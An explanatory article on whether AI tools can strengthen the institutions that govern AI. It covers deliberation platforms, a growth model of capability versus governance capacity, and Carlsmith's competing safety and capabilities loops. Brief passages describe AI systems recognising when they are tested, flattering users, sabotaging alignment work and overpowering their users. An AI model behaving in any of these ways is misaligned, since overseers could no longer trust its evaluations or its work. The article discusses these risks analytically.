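# Using AI to Improve the Institutions That Govern AI

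## What the feedback loop is and what it needs to work

Some researchers and officials argue that AI can improve the institutions that govern it. AI tools can help people deliberate, check facts, forecast and negotiate, and an institution that does these things better should write better rules for AI. If those rules make AI systems safer and more dependable, the institution will have better tools for its next decision, and each advance in AI would also improve how AI is governed.

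In a hypothetical example, a regulator drafts a rule on how companies must test AI models before release, and ten thousand people send comments. The regulator's three officials cannot read them all closely, so they use an AI model to sort and summarise them. About forty hospital interpreters complain, in different words, that the draft requires tests only in English, although the models make more mistakes in other languages. The AI model combines their complaints in one summary, and the officials add other languages to the rule. When the company that supplies the regulator's model runs the required tests, it finds and fixes a fault, so the next version summarises comments in Vietnamese or Somali more accurately. The regulator then uses that version for comments on its next rule.

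Current models can do the summarising. But the feedback loop works only if several steps in a row succeed, and success at one step is little evidence that the next will succeed.

### Basic terms

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach better judgments or decisions together than its members would reach alone. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) describe it as coming from interaction and mutual feedback, unlike the wisdom of crowds, which comes from averaging many independent guesses. Studies they review found a general factor in groups, similar to general intelligence in individuals, that predicts how well a group will do across many kinds of task. This factor does not correlate strongly with the average intelligence of the members or with that of the most intelligent member. Groups tend to score higher when their members are sensitive to one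 another and share speaking time evenly. So a very capable machine may not help a committee much, and could harm it if members start deferring to the machine and stop arguing with each other.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops new ways of governing technology, uses the term more broadly to mean how a society sets its priorities and carries them out, including through markets and national democracies. Under this definition, a group needs to be able to act on its conclusions as well as reason well.

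Two kinds of institution matter for the loop. A deliberative institution is a body or procedure in which people weigh reasons together before deciding, such as a parliament or a citizens' assembly. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. An information institution is a body or procedure that establishes what a society takes to be true or likely, such as fact-checking, official statistics, science or forecasting. The two depend on each other, because an assembly can reason carefully from false figures, and ministers may not read the accurate figures that a statistical office publishes.

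Most of these tools run on large language models, AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and can write, summarise, answer questions and carry out tasks. The tools are meant to increase governance capacity, meaning how well institutions can understand AI, make decisions about it and enforce them.

### The pacing problem

The case for such tools starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and bodies that govern it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs this problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: early in a technology's life people can still steer it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, changing course is expensive. Lawmakers can try to avoid this dilemma by writing rules that mention no particular technology. The drafters of the 1976 US copyright statute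 tried this, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that they still did not foresee the disputes that home video recorders and streaming would bring. The article describes the resulting choice as one between "reckless action" and "paralysis".

The gap is unusually wide for AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give an example of a rule that the technology partly overtook. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computation went into training them, assuming that more training makes a model more capable and therefore riskier. Developers then found that they could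 also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold on training computation does not count.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that, in one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend holds, a law that takes three years will arrive when systems can handle tasks about 35 to 500 times as long as when work on it began. The pace may since have picked up. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now does more of the development work.

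Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The proposed tools look most attractive here, because a regulator that could gather and digest evidence in weeks instead of years could act early and still base its rules on evidence.

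How far that goes depends on why institutions are slow, and reading and analysis account for only some of the delay. Developers know what data they used and what problems came up in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed, and AI can't summarise documents that the regulator has never received. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to a different cause. Congress never dealt with the problems of the markets that AI now builds on, such as search, app stores and cloud computing, so the government keeps stretching laws that it wrote for other industries, and the problems each workaround creates grow over time. Regulators also lack money. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration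 spends overseeing drugs. One of her remedies would speed up regulation without AI. Congress would set firm statutory deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, as it once did for hazardous waste.

Suppose a rule takes 36 months and officials spend four of them reading and analysing comments. A tool that did this work instantly would bring the rule out after 32 months, a saving of 11 percent. To close much of the gap, AI would also have to help people reach agreement sooner or write rules that need fewer repairs later.

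### The Collective Intelligence Project's whitepaper

Much of the idea's present form comes from the whitepaper with which Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project. They begin with the "transformative technology trilemma". They argue that the camps debating a powerful technology all assume society must give up one of progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) or safety (avoiding disproportionate risks), and they name the failure that follows from each sacrifice.

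"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety. Private profit drives development, the public takes part as consumers and investors, and whoever can afford a risk takes it. The whitepaper credits this path with advances such as the gene-editing method CRISPR but faults it for weak public oversight. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation. A few states or companies control the technology, on the assumption that wider involvement would be too slow or too dangerous. One of the whitepaper's examples is China's strict response to Covid, which ended in protests and a sudden reversal. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress to keep power local and widely shared, and a society on this path may underinvest in things like nuclear power and new medicines.

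Siddarth and colleagues illustrate the trilemma but do not test it. Its last category is too broad because it groups EU regulation and antitrust with calls for degrowth, even though a regulator that holds back one product may keep the public willing to accept many later ones. The rest of their argument does not depend on the trade-off being unavoidable, only on the weaker claim that existing institutions serve the three goals badly together and that people could design better ones.

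The Collective Intelligence Project proposed doing research and development on institutions, much as companies do on products, by building a new procedure, trying it, measuring it and changing it. One branch of the work is finding out what people value, through citizens' assemblies, new voting methods, prediction markets and online deliberation. Machine learning can support this by summarising arguments, helping to cite evidence and picking out comments that appeal to people with different outlooks. The other branch concerns the organisations that build technology, and includes companies with capped returns for investors and boards that the public helps to choose. The project acknowledged that many promising mechanisms existed in theory, without the data to show how well they work in different settings.

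The whitepaper treats AI mainly as something to govern and occasionally as an aid. The feedback loop is clearer in a talk by one of the founders, Siddarth, in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*. She described a collaborative process in the United States that gave patients, experts and others a say over the algorithm that matches donated kidneys to recipients. She admired the process, but it took ten years. She argued that a procedure like that can work for a few of the highest-stakes decisions, but that AI involves too many decisions to use it for all of them. She suggested deliberation platforms that "both utilize and feed back into LLMs", with language models summarising views, translating between groups and drafting statements that most people can accept. She ended by saying "These are questions of power", a caveat that applies to everything since, because a better procedure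 changes nothing until someone with authority has to follow it.

### The four links

It helps to take the loop apart. The following breakdown into four links is this reference's own:

1. Better AI makes better tools.
2. The tools improve an institution's decisions.
3. The decisions bind those who build or use AI.
4. AI governed in this way is safer and more useful to the institution.

To find out whether better AI makes better tools, an institution has to test the tools on its own task. The officials in the example could label a sample of comments by hand and check whether each new model misses fewer of the rare objections. A higher score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, is a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting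 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so an office that chose its summariser by benchmark would not have noticed the drop in reliability.

Showing that tools improve decisions requires a comparison. Two teams could work on the same draft rule, one with the tool and one without, and outside judges could score the results without knowing which was which. It is hard to agree beforehand on what "better" means. Forecasts and factual claims can eventually be checked against reality, but conflicts of value can't be settled that way. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines which goal a society should be optimised for. Researchers can still measure whether the officials knew of every serious objection, or whether the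 losing side thought the procedure fair. Hours saved and user satisfaction are easier to measure, but they are weaker evidence because a team can reach a bad decision quickly and still like the tool. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) treats the claim that these tools improve decisions as a hypothesis that still needs evidence, starting with the conditions under which AI in a meeting helps people reason without distracting, biasing or intimidating them.

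The evidence for binding force is partly legal and partly behavioural. The legal evidence is who has to comply and what happens to a company that refuses. The behavioural evidence is something a company did that it would otherwise not have done. A recommendation that a ministry publishes and files away fails this test, as does a company's promise to take public views into account. The best-known real case to test against this standard is Taiwan's 2024 citizens' assembly and the fraud law that followed it. Even where rules exist, their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured, according to the United Nations panel, which counts dozens of AI governance instruments already in use.

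The last link claims both that governed AI is safer and that it is more useful to the institution, and either could be true without the other. To test whether it is safer, one could compare incidents before and after a rule, or between companies it covers and companies it doesn't. Model test results alone would not settle the question because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. A rule that stops a model from helping with biological weapons could do the public a great deal of good without improving the summaries AI writes for the regulator, in which case the loop would not have closed.

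Testing the loop therefore means following one institution all the way round and showing that it began its second round in a better position because of the first. Evidence for one link doesn't show this. Nor would good results for all four links, if they came from a summarising trial in one city, an assembly in another and a binding rule that officials wrote without any AI. The hardest part to establish is that the first round caused the improvement, because AI companies release better models every few months whatever regulators do. The regulator in the example would probably have a better summariser next year even if a court had struck its rule down.

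AI and its governance may therefore improve together with only a loose connection between them, which Konya, Turan and colleagues call "correlated but not coupled" in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Even when the governance feedback loop works, it has to keep up with another loop, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) centres on the competition between these two loops.

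## How strong the loop has to be

Supporters of the loop differ on how strong it has to be. For some, it is enough that better AI makes better governance possible. Others need governance to improve as fast as AI does, or at least fast enough to slow AI down in time. A successful trial of an AI tool in one committee would support the first claim but would not show that governance can improve that quickly.

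### Weak and strong symbiotic improvement

Konya and colleagues call it "symbiotic improvement" when the system that governs an AI gets better as the AI does. They call the governing system an alignment system and define it broadly, as anything that finds out what people want and then picks the actions whose predicted effects best fit those wishes. Both a legislature and the process that trains a language model can work this way.

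They count the improvement as weak when AI and its governance are correlated but not coupled. Their example is Remesh and Polis, two platforms on which large groups write statements and vote on each other's. Groups had used such platforms to help draft policies for AI. Within months of GPT-4's release, Remesh was using the model to write better questions and summarise the answers, and developers had connected Polis to a new tool that summarises discussions. A process that helps to govern AI was therefore using better AI, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The platforms could have ignored the new model, or adopted it and got worse.

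Under strong symbiotic improvement, a particular alignment system must get better whenever the particular AI it governs gets better, so the improvement doesn't depend on luck. Konya and colleagues sketch how this might work by giving a language model three jobs in its own oversight. The model predicts the effects of an answer it might give, extends a record of people's wishes to questions nobody asked them, and judges whether the predicted effects match those wishes. A model that improves at predicting consequences and understanding statements should do all three jobs better, and practice at the jobs might make it more capable in general. Konya and colleagues knew of no existing system with this property and call the mechanism a conjecture that needs experiments.

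The sketch assumes that the model makes different mistakes as an actor than as a judge. If a model wrongly predicts that people prefer short answers to complete ones, it will give short answers and also grade them as what people want. More capability helps only if it makes the model more accurate about people. The sketch also assumes that someone has already decided how to combine conflicting wishes into one decision. Konya and colleagues deliberately leave that open, and a better model wouldn't settle it. In their design, the model checks each item in the record of public wishes separately, so a richer record means more computation for each judgement.

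Even a working loop might not be enough, because the definition requires the overseer to improve but doesn't specify how fast. An overseer that gets 1 percent better each time the model gets 50 percent better would qualify. And if practice at oversight makes the model more capable in general, which Konya and colleagues count as a benefit, the model that needs overseeing also improves faster.

Strong improvement would also happen inside the training process of a company that had chosen to use it. Regulators and citizens' assemblies are outside that process, so for now they can hope only for weak improvement. Konya and colleagues expect the obstacles there to be mainly political, because giving the public more power over an institution takes power from the people who already have it.

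### Two loops in competition

Carlsmith cares more about how two loops compare than about whether improvement is guaranteed. In the capabilities loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them get better at handling more capable AI. It can help with safety progress (learning to develop each new level of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is) or capability restraint (being able to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it). The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop, so that developers never build something they can't control.

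Most of what public institutions could contribute falls under risk evaluation and restraint. Officials might use AI to forecast the effects of a release, or to negotiate an agreement and check that the parties keep it. Carlsmith puts the general quality of a society's institutions in a separate category, "backdrop capacity". He thinks it could matter a good deal, but doubts that people worried about losing control of AI should focus on it, because its effect on that risk is diffuse. On this view, a tool for verifying limits on AI chips deserves priority over one that improves parliamentary debate in general. The broader case for the loop also assumes that general improvements reach AI policy in time.

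Outpacing and restraining can also conflict. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that if society relies heavily on restraining AI, the safety loop can't draw on more capable AI, so the feedback stalls.

His plan therefore centres on a range of capability he calls the "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint, but safeguards still prevent it from disempowering humanity. Society would try to reach this range, stay there as long as possible and use the AI to make these improvements. Restraint in this range achieves more than an earlier pause would, because very useful AI is available to use during the added time.

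Carlsmith isn't sure that anyone will benefit from the range. It may not exist if any AI that could transform governance could also overpower its users. Developers may pass through it in a few months. Or people may fail to get useful work out of capable AI, perhaps because they can't tell good work from bad or because the AI is sabotaging the work. But he suggests that the range may begin at different points for different tasks, and that helping people coordinate may take less capable AI than alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. If so, governance could benefit earlier.

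He also admits that early attempts at restraint could build the alliances, infrastructure and habits that make later ones easier, so restraint may not be a limited resource to save for the right moment. A government that plans to race until the danger is close and then slow down gives others little reason to believe it will slow down.

A reader commented below the essay that its diagrams show one actor, with one level of capability and one level that it can handle safely. In reality, each company and country has its own levels, and humanity's safety depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew about the complications and had chosen simplicity. That seems fair for an essay on strategy, but a regulator can't ignore these differences. If it slows only the most careful company, the safety loop may look stronger on paper while a less careful competitor takes the lead.

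### Good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden gives a different argument for acting early, based on how a society forms its beliefs. The piece was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI. Finnveden argues that people often choose the truth when they can clearly see the choice. But people who reason badly can't easily see which methods lead to the truth, so they may keep choosing bad ones. Good reasoning also reinforces itself, because it helps people recognise and adopt better methods.

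Suppose two ministries buy the same AI forecasting tool. One has a statistics office that scores the tool's predictions, notices that they are overconfident about company promises, and gets the supplier to fix the problem. After three years, the tool has improved that ministry. The other ministry has no such office, and its officials keep the tool because its forecasts agree with theirs, so over the same period it entrenches their errors.

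Finnveden calls this case plausible but less solid than the case that AI's influence on reasoning is important. The weakest premise in this case is that people will choose the truth once they can see it. He acknowledges that political and self-serving motives distort beliefs today and won't automatically go away. For example, a minister may know that a forecast is accurate and still suppress it.

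His partial answer is to get people to commit to a method before they know its results. Most people expect a reliable method to support what they already believe, so they may welcome it in advance and resist it once it contradicts them. A parliament could agree now on how it will judge AI forecasts, before any party knows whom they will embarrass.

Finnveden estimates that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is a personal judgement, based on his view that most powerful people don't want a takeover and mainly underestimate the risk. If they understood the risk and took it anyway because their rivals were doing so, better beliefs would help much less.

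### Would honest AI advisers warn against acceleration?

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, goes further and suggests that good reasoning could itself stop a dangerous intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress becomes very fast. He sets three conditions: people must trust their AI advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and the advisers must share enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning. If these hold and an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers would warn against it, and humanity could coordinate around the warning.

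He imagines this happening in two ways. Advisers might help most people in the world reach the same conclusion, and once everyone knew that everyone else had reached it, continuing to race could become politically hard. Or governments might all receive good strategic advice and find an agreement that leaves each of them better off. He insists that nobody should build the desired answer into the advisers, because that would destroy the trust the idea depends on.

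Goldhaber lists many ways this could fail. For example, advisers might flatter their users, or people might be unable to check whether their advice is wise. In a later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. He also worries that different groups will follow different advisers, some cautious and some not.

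Even advice that avoids all these failures may not lead to coordination, because an honest adviser may correctly tell a government to race. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith gives numbers that help show when this could happen. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He supposes that the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first and 60 percent if the rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries would have wanted.

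Suppose an adviser values extinction at 0, a world led by their own country at 1, and a world led by the rival at v, and that mutual restraint leads to a world halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so the adviser would recommend holding back whenever v is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4v, so the adviser would recommend rushing.

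For most values of v, then, each country should do what it expects the other to do. Advisers could help a lot here by convincing each side that the other understands the danger and will hold back. But an honest adviser would tell a government to rush if that government regarded its rival's victory as hardly better than extinction. So Goldhaber also has to assume that the people receiving the advice have interests that overlap enough. An adviser can point out the overlap, and may even change what they value, but accurate advice alone doesn't make them agree.

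### A simple model of the race

None of these arguments includes a figure for how strong the loop must be. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate which quantities matter.

Let AI capability grow at a rate g per year, measured in logarithms. With g = 1, capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year. Let governance capacity grow at

b + e·g

Here b is the growth institutions would achieve without AI, for example by hiring more staff, and e·g is the growth AI adds. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent, and e is the product of the elasticities of the first three links in the loop.

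Suppose that a 1 percent rise in AI capability makes the tools 0.8 percent better, that a 1 percent improvement in the tools makes decisions 0.5 percent better, and that a 1 percent improvement in decisions adds 0.5 percent to governance capacity once those decisions are binding. Then e = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If b = 0.1 and g = 1, governance capacity grows at 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, or about 35 percent a year. That would be extraordinary for a government agency, but capability still grows 0.7 faster, so the ratio of capability to governance capacity doubles every year.

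Raising e or slowing AI progress could keep the ratio steady. At the same speed of AI progress, e would have to rise to 0.9, which means an average elasticity of about 0.97 at each link. With e unchanged, g would have to fall to b/(1 − e) = 0.125, so that capability doubled every five and a half years instead of every eight months.

Changing one assumption at a time shows where effort pays.

| Assumption | e | Annual growth of governance capacity | Ratio multiplies each year by |
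|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions use no AI | 0 | 0.10 | 2.46 |
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.30 | 2.01 |
| Tools improve one for one with AI | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.92 |
| Decisions improve one for one with tools | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Decisions and binding rules both respond one for one | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Starting values, with AI progress halved | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.35 |

With these numbers, perfecting the tools barely strengthens the loop, because most of the gain is lost between the tool and the enforced rule. An office could strengthen the loop more by improving how officials use the tools and by making their decisions binding.

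Halving AI progress also halves what AI adds to governance, as Carlsmith's footnote warns. But as long as e is below 1, the slowdown sets capability back more than governance, so it still helps. If e were above 1, faster AI progress would make AI easier to govern. This is the strongest version of the claim that each advance in AI can improve how AI is governed. It holds only if every step from model to enforced rule loses almost nothing, or if some step amplifies the gains.

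Governance capacity may not need to grow as fast as capability. For example, a rule that makes companies test models before release can cover a much more capable model without a rewrite. If governance capacity needs to grow only half as fast, the starting values allow g to rise to 0.1/(0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.33, so capability could double roughly every two years. At g = 1, an e of 0.4 would be enough, and making decisions respond one for one to better tools would achieve that. With e above 0.5, governance would keep up however fast capability grew. But the need for governance could also grow faster than capability, for instance if more capable systems interact in ways that no single agency oversees. The result therefore depends on how fast that need grows relative to capability, which may be harder to measure than anything else in the model.

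### Putting real numbers into the model

The value g = 1 may be too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, at which leading models succeed half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a g of about 1.9. Measured from 2019, it has doubled every 196 days, which gives about 1.3. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up would raise the estimate. With g = 1.9 and the other starting values unchanged, the ratio would multiply by about 4 each year.

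Task length is a doubtful measure of how hard AI is to govern, though. A model that can work alone for eight hours doesn't obviously need twice as much governance as one that can work for four. METR also notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The elasticities may be too generous. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks from their jobs. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but having a better model helped much less. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by 8 percent, while the quality of the work people did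 with AI hardly changed from one generation to the next, even though the models working alone kept improving. People seem to have stopped once the work was good enough.

If capability grows at g = 1, an 8 percent annual saving in time implies an elasticity of about 0.08 from AI to human work. The starting value for that part of the loop was 0.4. With 0.08, e falls to 0.04 and the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, close to the result with no AI. The comparison is rough because Merali tested models up to 2025 in a simple chat window, on tasks of about 26 minutes, and none of the tasks involved writing regulations. AI agents that carry out a whole analysis could avoid the limit that people put on quality, but officials would then have to trust work they hadn't done themselves.

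His results also show why a one-off gain differs from a loop. Suppose introducing AI doubles an agency's governance capacity once, and capacity then grows at 0.3 as before. If the ratio doubles each year, the agency has gained one year. To gain more, it has to get better at using each new generation of models.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes the race as a "capability-control gap" between AI's capabilities and the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to control them. That gap is a difference, whereas the model here uses a ratio. If capability rises from 100 to 200 while control rises from 50 to 100, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same. Neither capability nor control has a natural unit, so anyone who uses either measure to claim that governance is keeping up should explain why that measure reflects the danger.

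The value of e could also be negative, because AI could weaken the institutions that use it. Faster progress would then make AI harder to govern and the institutions worse at governing it.

### The objection that institutions are too slow

In the model so far, institutions act instantly. If a rule instead takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement, then at g = 1 the systems it covers would be about seven times as capable as the ones its drafters studied. At METR's rate since 2023, they would be almost 50 times as capable.

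*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other machines, suggests measuring such delays in three parts: the time before anyone reports a change, the time an institution takes to respond, and the time before help reaches the people who have lost out. An office that measured each part could see whether AI was shortening the longest delay or one that hardly matters. In the earlier example of a 36-month rule, an AI tool that read comments instantly saved four months. At g = 1, capability would then grow 14-fold instead of 20-fold before the rule took effect. This is useful, but the rule would still be badly out of date.

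One reason to expect such limits to persist is that AI wouldn't speed up everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide on his response to Khrushchev. AI could cause a similar speed-up, but people would still think and learn at human speed, elections would still follow the calendar, and treaties could still take years to negotiate even with superintelligent help. In the model, e would therefore fall as g rose, because steps that AI can't shorten would make up a growing share of the delay.

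The usual reply is that institutions need only gain enough time for safety work, not match AI's speed, and that AI might help them do this. Carlsmith argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He prefers a system that applies at every new stage of development over a single pause after which the race resumes. The system would include a way to approve the next stage once developers meet its safety standards.

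Suppose governments impose a pause that cuts g from 1 to 0.125 for two years, after which g returns to 1. In the model, the ratio of capability to governance capacity holds steady for those two years instead of quadrupling. It then doubles every year again, so the pause by itself only postpones the problem by two years. For a pause to do more, people have to use the time to finish safety research, strengthen institutions or reach lasting agreements.

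Although a pause would stall the feedback from better AI, as Carlsmith says, institutions could still make some progress with the AI they already had. The model assumes that institutions absorb each new capability at once, but real ministries take years to buy software and train staff, so a pause would let them catch up with existing tools. That's also why restraint within Carlsmith's useful range looks more valuable than an earlier pause.

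Delay postpones whatever good advanced AI would do, and people face other dangers while they wait. Using rough estimates of those dangers, Carlsmith calculates that continued delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects that to be possible for at least a few years. He also discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only people alive today and finds that delays of more than a few years generally aren't worthwhile for them. Either way, the case for delay depends on how quickly safety improves in the meantime, so an institution that asks for a pause should be able to show what it is getting done.

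Carlsmith himself questions the reply because restraint is an especially political problem. It depends on what governments and companies want, and extra AI labour may do less to change that than to advance technical research. AI can draft a treaty or design a way to verify it without making either side willing to sign.

Institutions can also do some of the slow work beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. A parliament could spend three years on rules tied to that sign and have them take effect the day it appears. This answers the speed objection better than a faster comment process, though only for dangers someone foresaw. It also requires reliable information from inside the companies, because the sign would appear there first.

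### If AI helps its own developers first

Even a well-prepared institution could lose the race if AI learns to automate capabilities research well before it can do much for safety. Carlsmith worries about this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and explains why by comparing how people judge different kinds of work. In much capabilities research, they can check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can run experiments and test predictions. But in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Developers can train AI most easily where success is easy to check. In a reply to a comment on the essay, Carlsmith said it was very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

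Finnveden similarly distinguishes building technology from understanding the world. Builders usually get quicker feedback from experiments, can use more precise mathematical models and can divide the work into separate parts. Understanding the world tends to require messy evidence from many fields and is more exposed to political bias. He counts AI research as building, and policy development and forecasting as understanding.

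Some governance work is easier to check. Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened, and engineers can test a device that monitors AI chips. Carlsmith is less worried about checking AI's work in those areas than in the conceptual parts of alignment research. A regulator might therefore get good forecasts and inspection tools fairly early, but wait much longer for trustworthy advice on whose interests a rule should protect. Some of the work could also happen sooner if, for instance, people collected the data and questions needed to train AI on policy problems.

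In the model, governance falls far behind if help arrives late, even if the help is excellent. Suppose AI research on AI doubles g to 2 while e stays at 0.2 for the next two years. The ratio of capability to governance capacity then grows 20-fold. If e then jumped to 0.95, the ratio would only stop growing. To bring it back to where it started within six years, e would have to reach 1.2.

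## Using AI to help citizens deliberate

People have to decide among themselves whose interests a rule should protect until AI can give trustworthy advice on such questions, and many would want to even then. This is hard to do well with more than a few people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma: equal influence, mass participation and careful discussion tend to conflict. An election gives everyone one vote but requires no discussion. A citizens' assembly combines equality with discussion by staying small, usually between 50 and 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*).

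AI could loosen this constraint because it can question thousands of people, or read what they write, at the same time. The benefits and risks for an organiser depend on which part of the work AI takes over.

### What an organiser can hand to AI

Suppose a city wants its residents' advice on whether police should use live facial recognition. AI could help each resident think through the question before a group discussion. It could then moderate the discussion, for example by sharing out speaking time. It could also map opinions to show where residents agree and disagree, or draft a statement for them to accept or amend. It could even speak for residents who don't take part.

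Using AI only for preparation is attractive because it leaves the discussion itself to the participants. The argument for using AI to moderate is mostly about cost, since ten thousand residents in groups of ten would need a thousand human moderators. Software can already do the routine part. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Taiwan used for its 2024 assembly, automatically gives people turns to speak and keeps to a timed agenda. Language models can also help people phrase their arguments. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model suggested better wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, and the participants' views on policy didn't shift.

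Mapping lets people contribute in a few minutes, without reading thousands of comments. A drafted statement gives the city a text it can act on. Representation could bring in shift workers and parents of young children, who rarely have a free weekend for an assembly. But it leaves people the least to do themselves, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

### Preparing people to disagree

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of preparation for group deliberation. The researchers put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

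Everyone first read the same neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to an AI chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered much the same questions alone, in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Then the groups met for a discussion without AI.

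The researchers scored each discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to measure, among other things, whether speakers give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The first figure means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The gain is modest, but seven minutes of computing costs very little.

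Writing alone produced no detectable improvement over the video. It also left people with slightly more extreme opinions, which fits a theory that people who reason alone mostly collect arguments for their own side. Since the two exercises covered the same questions, the benefit seems to come from getting responses.

The whole gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. In those 303 groups the advantage over the video was 0.38, and in the 88 one-sided groups there was no difference. An organiser therefore has to recruit people who disagree before this kind of preparation can help. That can be difficult. On public broadcasting, more than half of the trial's groups had nobody on one side.

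A city that tried this with an ordinary chatbot might get the opposite result. Enríquez and colleagues review experiments in which chatbots that agreed with users made them more extreme and more certain, and the users judged these chatbots unbiased. Li and colleagues warn that their result applies to a chatbot built to ask questions, not to commercial chatbots built to answer them.

A weakness of the trial is that Gemma 4, the language model that graded the messages, had also run the conversations beforehand. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of a second model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable. Gemma 4 could still give higher grades to the style of argument it had encouraged, so it would be more convincing to have people grade whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

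Better discussion also may not lead to better decisions. Across the whole session, people changed their opinions by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three conditions. The chatbot mainly made the change happen earlier. Before the discussion began, 30 percent of its users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. The similar overall change is good evidence that the chatbot didn't push people towards a conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the groups understood the policies any better. After the discussion, most differences in attitude between the conditions had faded.

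### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is open-source software that AI companies and others have used to collect public views. An organiser posts a question with a few short statements to start. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own for others to vote on. Nobody has to vote on every statement. Polis has no reply button because, as Enríquez and colleagues explain, direct replies encourage people to attack each other instead of addressing the argument.

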